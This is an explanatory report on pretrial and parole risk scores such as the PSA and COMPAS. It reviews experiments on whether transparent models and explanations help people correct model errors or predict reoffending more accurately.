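# Whether transparent risk scores improve human decisions in experiments and courts

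## What is a transparent risk score, and how could it improve a decision?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a person's new arrest or missed court date. An official or a computer program calculates it from recorded facts about the person, mostly age and criminal history. Judges and parole boards in the United States often see these scores when deciding whether to release someone. In most places the score is only advisory, and a human makes the decision.

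Some of these scores are transparent, meaning that anyone can see and follow the inputs, weights and arithmetic. Others are black boxes, whose workings users can't follow, either because a company keeps them secret or because the model is too complex. One argument for transparency is fairness to defendants, who can hardly contest a score if they don't know how it was calculated. Another is that transparency might improve decisions, because a judge who sees how a score was calculated can better tell when to follow it and when to set it aside. This second argument is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong even if the fairness argument is right.

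### Where courts use risk scores

Soon after an arrest, a judge or other judicial officer decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. The law still presumes the person innocent, so the judge must weigh the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime against the harm of needless jail. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score for this decision. An undated survey of pretrial risk assessment instruments (PRAI), *Where are PRAI being used*, counted 11 whole states and another 178 counties that used one of the common national tools. The best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions now give to judges, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

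Scores are also used at sentencing, but *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes their role there as minor compared with bail and parole. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave before the sentence ends. Leah Wang's *Parole in Perspective* (2025), a review of 35 states, found that most of their boards consult a risk tool at some point and commonly depart from it. Scores only advise, except in Louisiana, where ProPublica reports that most current prisoners can seek parole only if an algorithm rates them low risk. One of these prisoners told its reporters that he had no idea how the scores worked.

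In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk assessment and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use rest on old-fashioned statistics. The typical tool gives points for each fact and adds them up, as criminologists have done since the 1920s. They found only one real-world case of advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Scoring one defendant

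The PSA is a good example because its whole method is public. A philanthropic foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for its development, which ended in 2013. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the designers wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the country without an interview with the arrested person. Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. It does not use race or gender.

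The developers got the weights from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each fact changes the odds of a yes-or-no event. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the researchers as saying that they rounded the resulting odds ratios to make scoring easier. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the event double when the fact is present.)

In this invented example, police have arrested a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending. He has one conviction for a misdemeanor, a lesser offence, and he missed one court date last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never received a jail or prison sentence. The table scores him using the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the official description of the tool. A dash means the fact is not used in that score.

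| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past 2 years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
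| Missed court dates, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from published conversion tables. For failure to appear, a total of 3 or 4 points becomes a score of 4. For new arrests, 7 or 8 points become a 5. The violence score is a simple flag that goes up at 4 points or more. (For failure to appear and for violence, a conviction of either kind earns one point, and having both kinds earns no more.)

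A second document, the decision-making framework, turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge, and each jurisdiction writes its own. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version of the one that Dane County, Wisconsin, used for a time. A violence flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition meant a recommendation of cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to get out. In all other cases, the recommendation was a signature bond, which is release without a deposit, if both six-point scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The shoplifter has a 4 and a 5, so his recommendation is cash bail.

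The same man would get a different recommendation in New Jersey. The New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, most of them checks for particular serious charges, and a grid for everyone else. His scores of 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrests lead to release at monitoring level 3, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. His risk is the same in both places, and only the local policy differs. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the PSA, would object to parts of both frameworks. Its *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) tells jurisdictions never to put detention or financial conditions in the grid.

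Because the arithmetic is open, anyone can also see how fragile a recommendation is. Had the shoplifter been 23, he would have lost two points, his new-arrest score would have dropped to 4, and Dane County's framework would have recommended a signature bond. The judge's printout has what one needs to notice this. As *Triage Score* describes it, it lists the scores, the values of the nine inputs, the events in the person's record behind those values, and the recommendation. (Staff may not compute official scores by hand, since the publisher wants to avoid slips, but nothing stops a judge or a defence lawyer from checking them.)

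### COMPAS, and whether openness costs accuracy

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and courts in several states have used it. The company publishes guidelines but not the full formula. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued unsuccessfully that a secret score violated his right to due process.

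Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that reconstructions of COMPAS suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum of factors. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is probably not linear, but she reads the company's documentation as describing a model that people could understand if they were allowed to see it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also compares COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors, with a model of three rules. The smaller model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

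Two models can be right equally often and still disagree about a given person, so a defendant can't use the three rules to learn why COMPAS gave him an 8. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the inputs harder to find, and longer forms are more likely to contain them. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 9% of forms with nine entries.

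Rudin argues more broadly that courts gain no accuracy by accepting a black box. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, as criminal records are, very different methods tend to predict about equally well, and *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) infers that an understandable model may well exist among the many good ones, though finding it can be hard. Wang and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. For predictions over two years, the best interpretable models came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the best black boxes on AUC, a measure of accuracy explained below. Over six months, the largest gap was 2.6 points. These differences are small, though in Kentucky a black box came first on every task. The interpretable models that did best were mostly sets of charts, which nobody could add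 up in their head, and the method that produces PSA-style point tables did somewhat worse in Kentucky. Still, the evidence for "little or no loss" seems good for this kind of data. It covers only the model's own predictions, not what a judge does after seeing them.

### Three questions about any score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that debates about risk scores often confuse: how well the score forecasts the event (its predictive validity), whether it forecasts better than an unaided human, and what happens to decisions when a human receives the score as advice. A good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a score that predicts better than judges will not change decisions if judges ignore it.

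A risk score is a function of recorded facts, f(X). The judge's own forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U is useful information that no database holds and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. U can make the judge's forecast more accurate than the score and ε can make it less accurate, so the judge probably does better in some cases and worse in others.

Predictive validity has the most evidence behind it, usually reported as the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. These tools therefore put roughly two-thirds to three-quarters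 of such pairs in the right order, which is useful but leaves a lot of room for a well-informed judge to disagree.

Researchers prefer the AUC to the share of correct predictions because that share is misleading when events are rare. In the Kentucky data of Wang and colleagues, 0.7% of people were convicted of a new violent offence within six months. A model that never predicted violence would be right 99.3% of the time but would miss everyone who was convicted.

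A decision can also go wrong in two directions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. It counts a decision as a false positive when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have done no wrong if released without it, and as a false negative when someone released without bail goes on to commit misconduct. Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. If Dane County had recommended cash bail from a score of 4 rather than 5, the recommendation would have covered more people who would go on to offend, but also more who would not. The right cutoff depends on how bad each error is, which statistics can't determine. False negatives are also easier to see, because they show up in arrest records, whereas nobody finds out what a person in jail would have done outside.

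### How a score could help: 1,000 cases

The third question is the one that matters for transparency. To illustrate it, suppose a judge decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and we know the right answer to each. Alone, the judge is right in 650 cases and the score in 700. They disagree in 300 cases, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. The score is right in 175 of these and the judge in 125. In the 700 cases where they agree, both are right in 525 and both are wrong in 175.

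| | Score right | Score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 525 | 125 |
| Judge wrong | 175 | 175 |

Suppose the judge now sees the score and the 700 decisions that agree with it stay the same. In each of the other 300 cases, the judge can keep the original decision or switch to the score's answer. The number of correct decisions is then 650 plus the switches that correct a mistake, minus the switches that introduce one.

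| What the judge does in the 300 disagreements | Good switches | Bad switches | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 650 |
| Always switches | 175 | 125 | 700 |
| Switches only when the score is right | 175 | 0 | 825 |
| Switches in 150 cases, of which 60 are right | 60 | 90 | 620 |

The last judge had a tool better than their own judgement, followed it in half of the disagreements, and did worse than with no tool at all. Choosing those 150 cases at random would have worked better. The score is right in 58% of the disagreements, so random switching would yield about 87 good switches and 63 bad ones, for a total of about 675. Only 40% of this judge's switches were good, so they were worse than chance at telling when to trust the score.

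The example also shows how much selection has to improve before the human earns a place in the process. With 150 switches, the judge needs more than 75 good ones to improve on working alone. To beat the score alone, the judge needs more than 100, or two in three. A result better than both the human and the score by themselves goes by the name of complementary performance, and it is the real prize, since otherwise one could do at least as well by leaving the decision to whichever of the two is better. (The tally treats all errors as equally bad, which few people would accept for bail, but the logic survives if one weights them.)

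On this view, transparency is meant to improve the choice of switches without making the score more accurate. Rudin stresses that it could help judges account for facts outside the database. Rudin says COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. With an open formula, they could see the gap and allow for it. Suppose our shoplifter missed his court date because he was in hospital. A judge who sees the PSA's points can see that the missed date added two points to one total and one to the other. Without those points, his scores would be 3 and 4, and the Dane County framework would recommend a signature bond. The same applies if the missed date was a clerical error and belonged to someone else with the same name. Openness could also stop a judge from counting a fact twice, by being harsher on the man for his youth when the score already includes two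 points for it.

All of this requires the judge to read the breakdown, notice what is unusual about the case, and adjust by about the right amount. The breakdown could also make decisions worse. A table of points may make a score look more reliable than an AUC of 0.7 warrants, or give a judge nine new things to dispute when the score is right. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger, so researchers have tested it by giving people clear and black-box versions of the same model.

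## Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

The most direct test so far suggests that seeing inside a model doesn't help people catch its mistakes, and sometimes makes them worse at it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. When the model was roughly right, both groups followed it about as closely. In three of the four experiments, those who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an apartment.

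Pricing apartments is very different from deciding bail, but researchers can check most of the price estimates against recorded sales. A court can't check predictions about people who stayed in jail.

### One prediction, four displays

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, maintenance fee, days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups also had a model, which used either two of these facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight. For each version, one group saw the model's weights and arithmetic (a clear model) and another saw only the predicted price (a black box). A fifth group had no model.

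The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Its prediction for an apartment with one bathroom and 1,000 square feet is $1.09 million. Participants would have seen $1.1 million, because the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000.

The predictions were the same in all four groups, so differences in people's estimates could not come from one model being more accurate. To achieve this, the researchers built the eight-feature model around the two-feature one. They kept its weights for bathrooms and square footage, fitted weights for the other six features, and picked apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. They also assigned people to groups at random, so a difference between groups has to come from the display or from chance.

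Participants began with ten practice apartments, learning the actual price after each one. They then saw twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten were ordinary, and the last two had odd layouts. The researchers put the odd ones at the end because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

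Let m be the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at that prediction, e the participant's own estimate of the price, and a the actual price. The main measures are:

- Simulation error, |m − g|, which is small if the person can work out what the model will predict.
- Deviation, |m − e|, which is small if the person follows the model closely.
- Prediction error, |a − e|, which is small if the person's estimate is accurate.

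A small deviation from the model's predictions is good on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large one is good on the unusual ones, where its predictions were far too high. A helpful display would therefore lower deviation in the first ten cases and raise it in the last two.

The researchers preregistered each experiment, publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted that people would simulate the clear two-feature model best and, on ordinary apartments, would follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box. They registered no directional prediction for the odd apartments, though they admit that they expected the clear models to help.

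### Ordinary apartments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
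| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model, so they had evidently read it and understood at least some of it. They did not follow it any more closely. The planned comparison was between their deviation of $155,000 and the $151,000 of the group with the eight-feature black box. It gave a p-value of 0.5, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up half the time even if the display made no difference. (Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

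Their estimates were no more accurate either. All four groups did much better than people without a model but worse than the model alone. The two-feature version's errors on these ten apartments average about $178,000. People who use a model commonly fail to outperform it, and seeing the formula did not change this. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a more recent experiment with house prices, participants also tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

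The group with the clear eight-feature model did worst on all three measures. Its members were even worse at guessing the model's output than people who had never seen a formula, probably because few can add eight weighted terms in their heads. The formula also subtracted money for extra rooms, to allow for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, which may have looked like a mistake. The researchers found the pattern only after looking at the data, and in the paper's 2018 draft they warn that the gap in simulation error between the two eight-feature groups could be due to chance. But the group also did poorly in the second experiment, so the effect is probably real. The effect on prediction error, which matters most, is small. The largest gap among the four groups was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

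This result is relevant to tools like the PSA, which has nine inputs. A judge with a full points table is in some ways more like the group that saw eight features than the group that saw two, although whole-number points are easier to add than dollar weights.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. Simulation error was $12,000 for the clear two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the other three displays. People again did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more or less closely than the eight-feature black box (p = 0.63).

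### The apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers made up the twelfth apartment, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, to exploit the model's large weight on bathrooms. The two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000, or about $1.52 million, and $700,000 of that is for the second and third bathrooms. If transparency helps anywhere, it should help here, because people could see the bad weight on the screen and knew that the apartment had only one bedroom.

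Participants with clear models corrected the model's price less than participants with black boxes did (p = 0.003). Average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The second experiment used scaled-down prices. The model predicted about $150,000, and the group averages ranged from $122,000 to $146,000. Participants with clear models again stayed closer to the model's prediction (p < 0.001).

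The evidence from the eleventh apartment is weaker. This real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates deviated from the model's prediction in either experiment. But the clear groups' estimates were further from the sale price than the black-box groups' in both the first experiment (p < 0.001) and the second (p = 0.008), and people who had no model came closest to the sale price.

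Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. A formula may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a certain person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Here, the relevant fact was the number of bedrooms, which participants knew but the two-feature model left out. Transparent risk scores are supposed to help judges allow for such gaps, but these participants could see the gap and mostly did not adjust for it.

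### Is information overload the reason?

The third experiment was meant to check the finding about following the model, using a different measure. Deviation has a weakness, which is that a final estimate close to the model's may come from someone it persuaded or from someone who agreed with it all along. Weight of advice separates the two. It needs an estimate from before the person sees the model's prediction (e₁) and another from after (e₂):

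weight of advice = |e₂ − e₁| / |m − e₁|

Suppose a participant first values an apartment at $1.0 million, learns that the model predicts $1.5 million, and settles on $1.3 million. The weight of advice is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the participant moved 60% of the way to the model's prediction. Someone who started at $1.3 million and stayed there would also deviate from the prediction by $200,000 but would have a weight of zero.

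In a pilot, the researchers asked for each first estimate just before showing the model's prediction. People with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen (p < 0.001), apparently because they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments. In the real experiment, the researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning a model. They recruited 1,000 new people and analysed the answers of 999. One group saw the black-box predictions labelled "Human Expert", which made no significant difference.

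The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, again not a significant difference (p = 0.21). The paper's conclusion that transparency doesn't change how closely people follow a model seems a little too simple. The planned test used only two of the four groups, but the appendix compares both clear groups with both black-box groups. In the first experiment, the clear groups followed the model slightly less on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, they gave it more weight, 0.64 in each clear group against 0.55 and 0.60 in the black-box groups (p = 0.001). The display may well have had some effect, but its direction changed with the procedure.

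Surprisingly, the disadvantage of the clear models on the three-bathroom apartment disappeared in the third experiment (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is information overload, in which a screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment's strange layout. Participants in the third experiment had already studied every apartment before they saw any model, so they were more likely to have noticed the layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the short formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so their anchor was too high. Those with a black box had wrongly assumed that the prediction would reflect the odd layout, so they had guessed lower and had a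 better anchor.

The fourth experiment tested this account on 800 new people, using only the two-feature model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. The experiment included two odd apartments, the one from before and an even less plausible one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For these apartments, half of the participants saw a notice saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. The table gives the average estimates.

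| Apartment | Notice | Model's rounded prediction | Clear model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the notice, people with the clear model lowered the rounded prediction for each apartment by about $70,000, while people with the black box lowered it by about $180,000 (p < 0.001 in both cases). With the notice, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

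Anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the gap, since the gap remained without it. The support for overload is more indirect. A notice that points to the odd feature would help anyone who had missed it, whatever the reason, as well as anyone who had noticed the bathrooms but thought the formula justified the price. The clear two-feature model also consists of only three numbers, which seems too little to overload people. If the amount of detail were the problem, the eight-feature display should have hurt people's judgments of the three-bathroom apartment more, but in the first experiment the number of features made no significant difference there. The researchers did not record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so they could not observe overload directly.

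Some people may not understand a regression formula. *Comparables XAI* (2026) had participants estimate values such as house prices. Some of the less technical participants struggled to understand the factors of a linear regression, though another participant found the method quite reasonable.

Based on their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own estimate first, warning them when a case is unusual, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The experiments give some support to the first two recommendations but did not test the third. Warnings are also harder to provide in court than in the experiments, where the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them for that reason. Software could flag a rare combination of recorded facts, but not a hospital stay that nobody had entered.

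### How much weight the finding can bear

The samples were large and the main tests were planned, so the results are unlikely to be flukes, but it is less clear how far they generalise. The participants were laypeople who spent a single session on one task with one type of model. They received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to study a formula. A judge has more experience and more at stake, but perhaps less time for each case.

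The evidence on catching mistakes is narrower still. It comes from three apartments, all with too many bathrooms for one bedroom and all overpriced by the model. Two of them were invented and have no true price, so one can't calculate how far each group was from the truth. An ordinary one-bedroom in the fourth experiment, with one bathroom and 788 square feet, had sold for $1.17 million, so it seems safe to say that $1.5 million was too much for the smaller apartment with three bathrooms. The experiments also included no cases where the model was badly wrong because it had the wrong inputs, which is the mistake a defence lawyer would look for first.

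### Later experiments

No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) came closest in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, with 796 people from Mechanical Turk and models of Airbnb prices. They showed each participant charts of the most important features in two models and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of features in the charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. As a placebo, some participants saw charts of random numbers, and they picked the better model 54.8% of the time. Participants who saw the real weights of two kinds of simple regression picked it 50.9% and 54.2% of the time. The ranking of the displays changed with the dataset, so any single percentage is weak evidence. Choosing between two models is also a different skill from correcting one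 prediction, but real information about a model's workings helped surprisingly little in this task too.

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) ran two preregistered experiments in which 1,511 people guessed, with advice from an AI, whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Some saw bar charts of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. The charts had no robust effect on how far people moved their guesses toward the AI's prediction (weight of advice). Telling people after each case what the couple had decided had a larger and more reliable effect, but neither the charts nor this feedback improved accuracy by much.

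Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, paid 280 people according to how well they forecast hourly bike rentals. Half saw charts of exactly how the model used the weather and the time of day. Among participants who had to choose between using the model and working alone, 63.9% of those with the charts chose the model, against 60.2% of those without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.72). Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Across all participants, the average error was 109 bikes with the charts and 116 without. This small difference favours transparency but was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers calculate that confirming an effect of that size would take about 1,300 participants. They showed the charts only once,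 before the forecasts began, and did not plant any large mistakes, so their result doesn't contradict the one about the three-bathroom apartment.

Professionals can make the opposite error and reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports on employees of a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. When the employees felt very uncertain, they accepted fewer recommendations from an interpretable model than from an uninterpretable one that performed about equally well, and their results were worse. After interviewing staff, the researchers concluded that people who could see how the model worked overestimated their understanding of it and so rejected good advice, which they called overconfident troubleshooting. This error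 may be the more relevant one for judges, who also have expertise and are free to disagree.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a contrary result from three preregistered experiments: one on manufacturing at Siemens, one in medicine, and one that gave the manufacturing task to laypeople. In all three, people who received explanations had higher balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on positive and negative cases) than people with a black box. However, the share of diseases that participants detected in the medical task did not rise significantly. Users with explanations also overruled fewer of the AI's correct decisions, which is a different benefit from catching its mistakes. An explanation of a single output may also work differently from an open formula, because it can direct attention to the case itself. Researchers would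 need to pool results over many tasks to know which pattern is more common.

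## Do scores and explanations make people better at predicting reoffending?

Seeing a risk score makes laypeople better at predicting who will reoffend or miss court, but they still do worse than the score alone. Adding an explanation has made little or no difference to their accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments between 2018 and 2023 that used real defendants' records, so researchers could check each prediction against what the defendant later did.

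### People with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them short profiles of 25 people arrested for felonies in large American counties. Participants estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A randomly chosen 304 also saw a risk score for each defendant. The score came from a machine-learning model that used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and past failures to appear. The profiles contained the same five facts, plus race and gender. The model's AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the PSA and COMPAS.

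Everyone received $2 and could earn up to $2 more for accuracy. The reward for each prediction was

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if not. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate.

| | Without the score | With the score | Score alone |
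|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate (cutoff at 50% risk) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Only 23.7% of the people who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases, while 64.1% did worse. Among the participants who described how they had used the score, the ten who said they followed it completely earned 0.81 on average, the nine who said they ignored it earned 0.77, and the rest earned 0.79. These groups are tiny, but the order is what we would expect if people's adjustments mostly made their predictions worse.

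In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the judge's results depended on knowing when to trust the score, and these participants seem to have been bad at that. The score's average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 depending on which 25 cases a participant saw, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done on their cases. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse (p = 0.02).

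On average, the score moved people's estimates 61% of the way from the other group's guesses to the score's own figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. That percentage isn't comparable to the 61%, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the person already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. If people and advice disagreed in 30% of cases, as in the earlier example, 7% of all cases would be nearly a quarter of the disagreements.

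### Different responses to black and white defendants

The participants who saw the score also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the unaided group's average guess, people moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants (p = 0.02). When it was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for defendants of both races. Their predictions were higher than the score 30.0% of the time for black defendants and 22.0% of the time for white defendants.

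Much of this second difference seems to come from double counting. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were young, had long records or had missed court before, even though the score already included these factors. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so this error affected them more. Once Green and Chen accounted for such factors, race had no significant relationship with how far participants departed from the score.

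Openness could in theory prevent this kind of mistake, and the next experiment tested that idea.

### Six ways of showing the same score

In March 2019, Green and Chen compared six conditions in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 new participants who each judged 40 defendants. They used the same payment rule as before and much the same model.

| Condition | What participants saw | Average reward | Compared with the plain score |
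|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Profile only | 0.750 | Worse |
| Plain score | Profile and score | 0.774 | – |
| Default | Answer form already filled in with the score | 0.75–0.78 | No significant difference |
| Explanation | Score, with the facts that had raised or lowered it most | 0.75–0.78 | No significant difference |
| Update | Profile first, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.782 | Better |
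| Feedback | Score, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | Worse |
| Score alone | – | 0.803 | Better |

The explanation did not improve accuracy or stop the double counting. People who saw it still tended to predict a higher risk than the score for black defendants and a lower risk for white ones (p < 0.001). They also relied on the score less when its prediction was better, as did people with the plain score or with feedback (p ≤ 0.04 for each group). In a parallel experiment, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The explanation was the only display with which they relied on the score more when its prediction was better (p = 0.006), but it did not make them significantly more accurate than the plain score did.

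Asking people for an estimate before showing them the score worked best, which fits the advice from the apartment experiments. Most of the benefit was already present in these first estimates, which earned 0.772, against 0.750 in the baseline group. Apparently, people had learned from earlier defendants' scores what a sensible estimate looks like. This condition also had the smallest racial differences. It is uncertain whether deciding first helps in general. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the effect as unclear and cites an experiment in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

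The failure of feedback is more surprising. It happened because each outcome is a yes or a no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. Such answers carry a heavy penalty, since they earn nothing when wrong.

In this sample, 32.3% of the defendants missed court or were rearrested, so someone who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would have earned about 0.78, as much as the best group of humans averaged. People without the score seem to overestimate risk in general, and much of the score's benefit may come from lowering their estimates. This is useful, but it takes much less skill than distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones, and telling people the average rate would probably achieve it too.

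### Feature weights and counterfactuals

The explanation in that experiment was a simple example of a feature-weight explanation, which tells the user how much each fact raised or lowered the output. A common method for producing one is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It splits a model's output for one person into the average output plus a contribution from each fact:

output = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

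A fact's contribution φ is the change in the output when that fact is added, averaged over all the orders in which the facts could be added one at a time. The averaging matters when facts interact, for example if youth raises the predicted risk more for people with many prior arrests. In a plain points table, where facts don't interact, a fact's contribution is the person's points for it minus the average person's points for it.

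A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the facts that would have changed the result. The shoplifter from the earlier example would have scored below 5 for new arrests if he had been 23, if he had had no pending charge, or if he had not missed court. The software library DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is designed to generate several varied counterfactuals. Counterfactuals describe only the model, so one about a pending charge is not evidence that dropping the charge would make the man less likely to offend.

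Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested both types with 559 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person received a flat $2.40 and rated the risk of 30 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores came from a new model with an AUC of 0.68. One group saw no score, and each of the other five saw one of the displays below. The gain is each group's improvement over unaided people, as a share of the improvement achieved by the score alone.

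| Display | Average reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score without explanation | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and all feature weights, in order | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and the strongest fact in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and three varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and three counterfactuals limited to age, prior convictions and seriousness of the charge | 0.74 | 0.38 |

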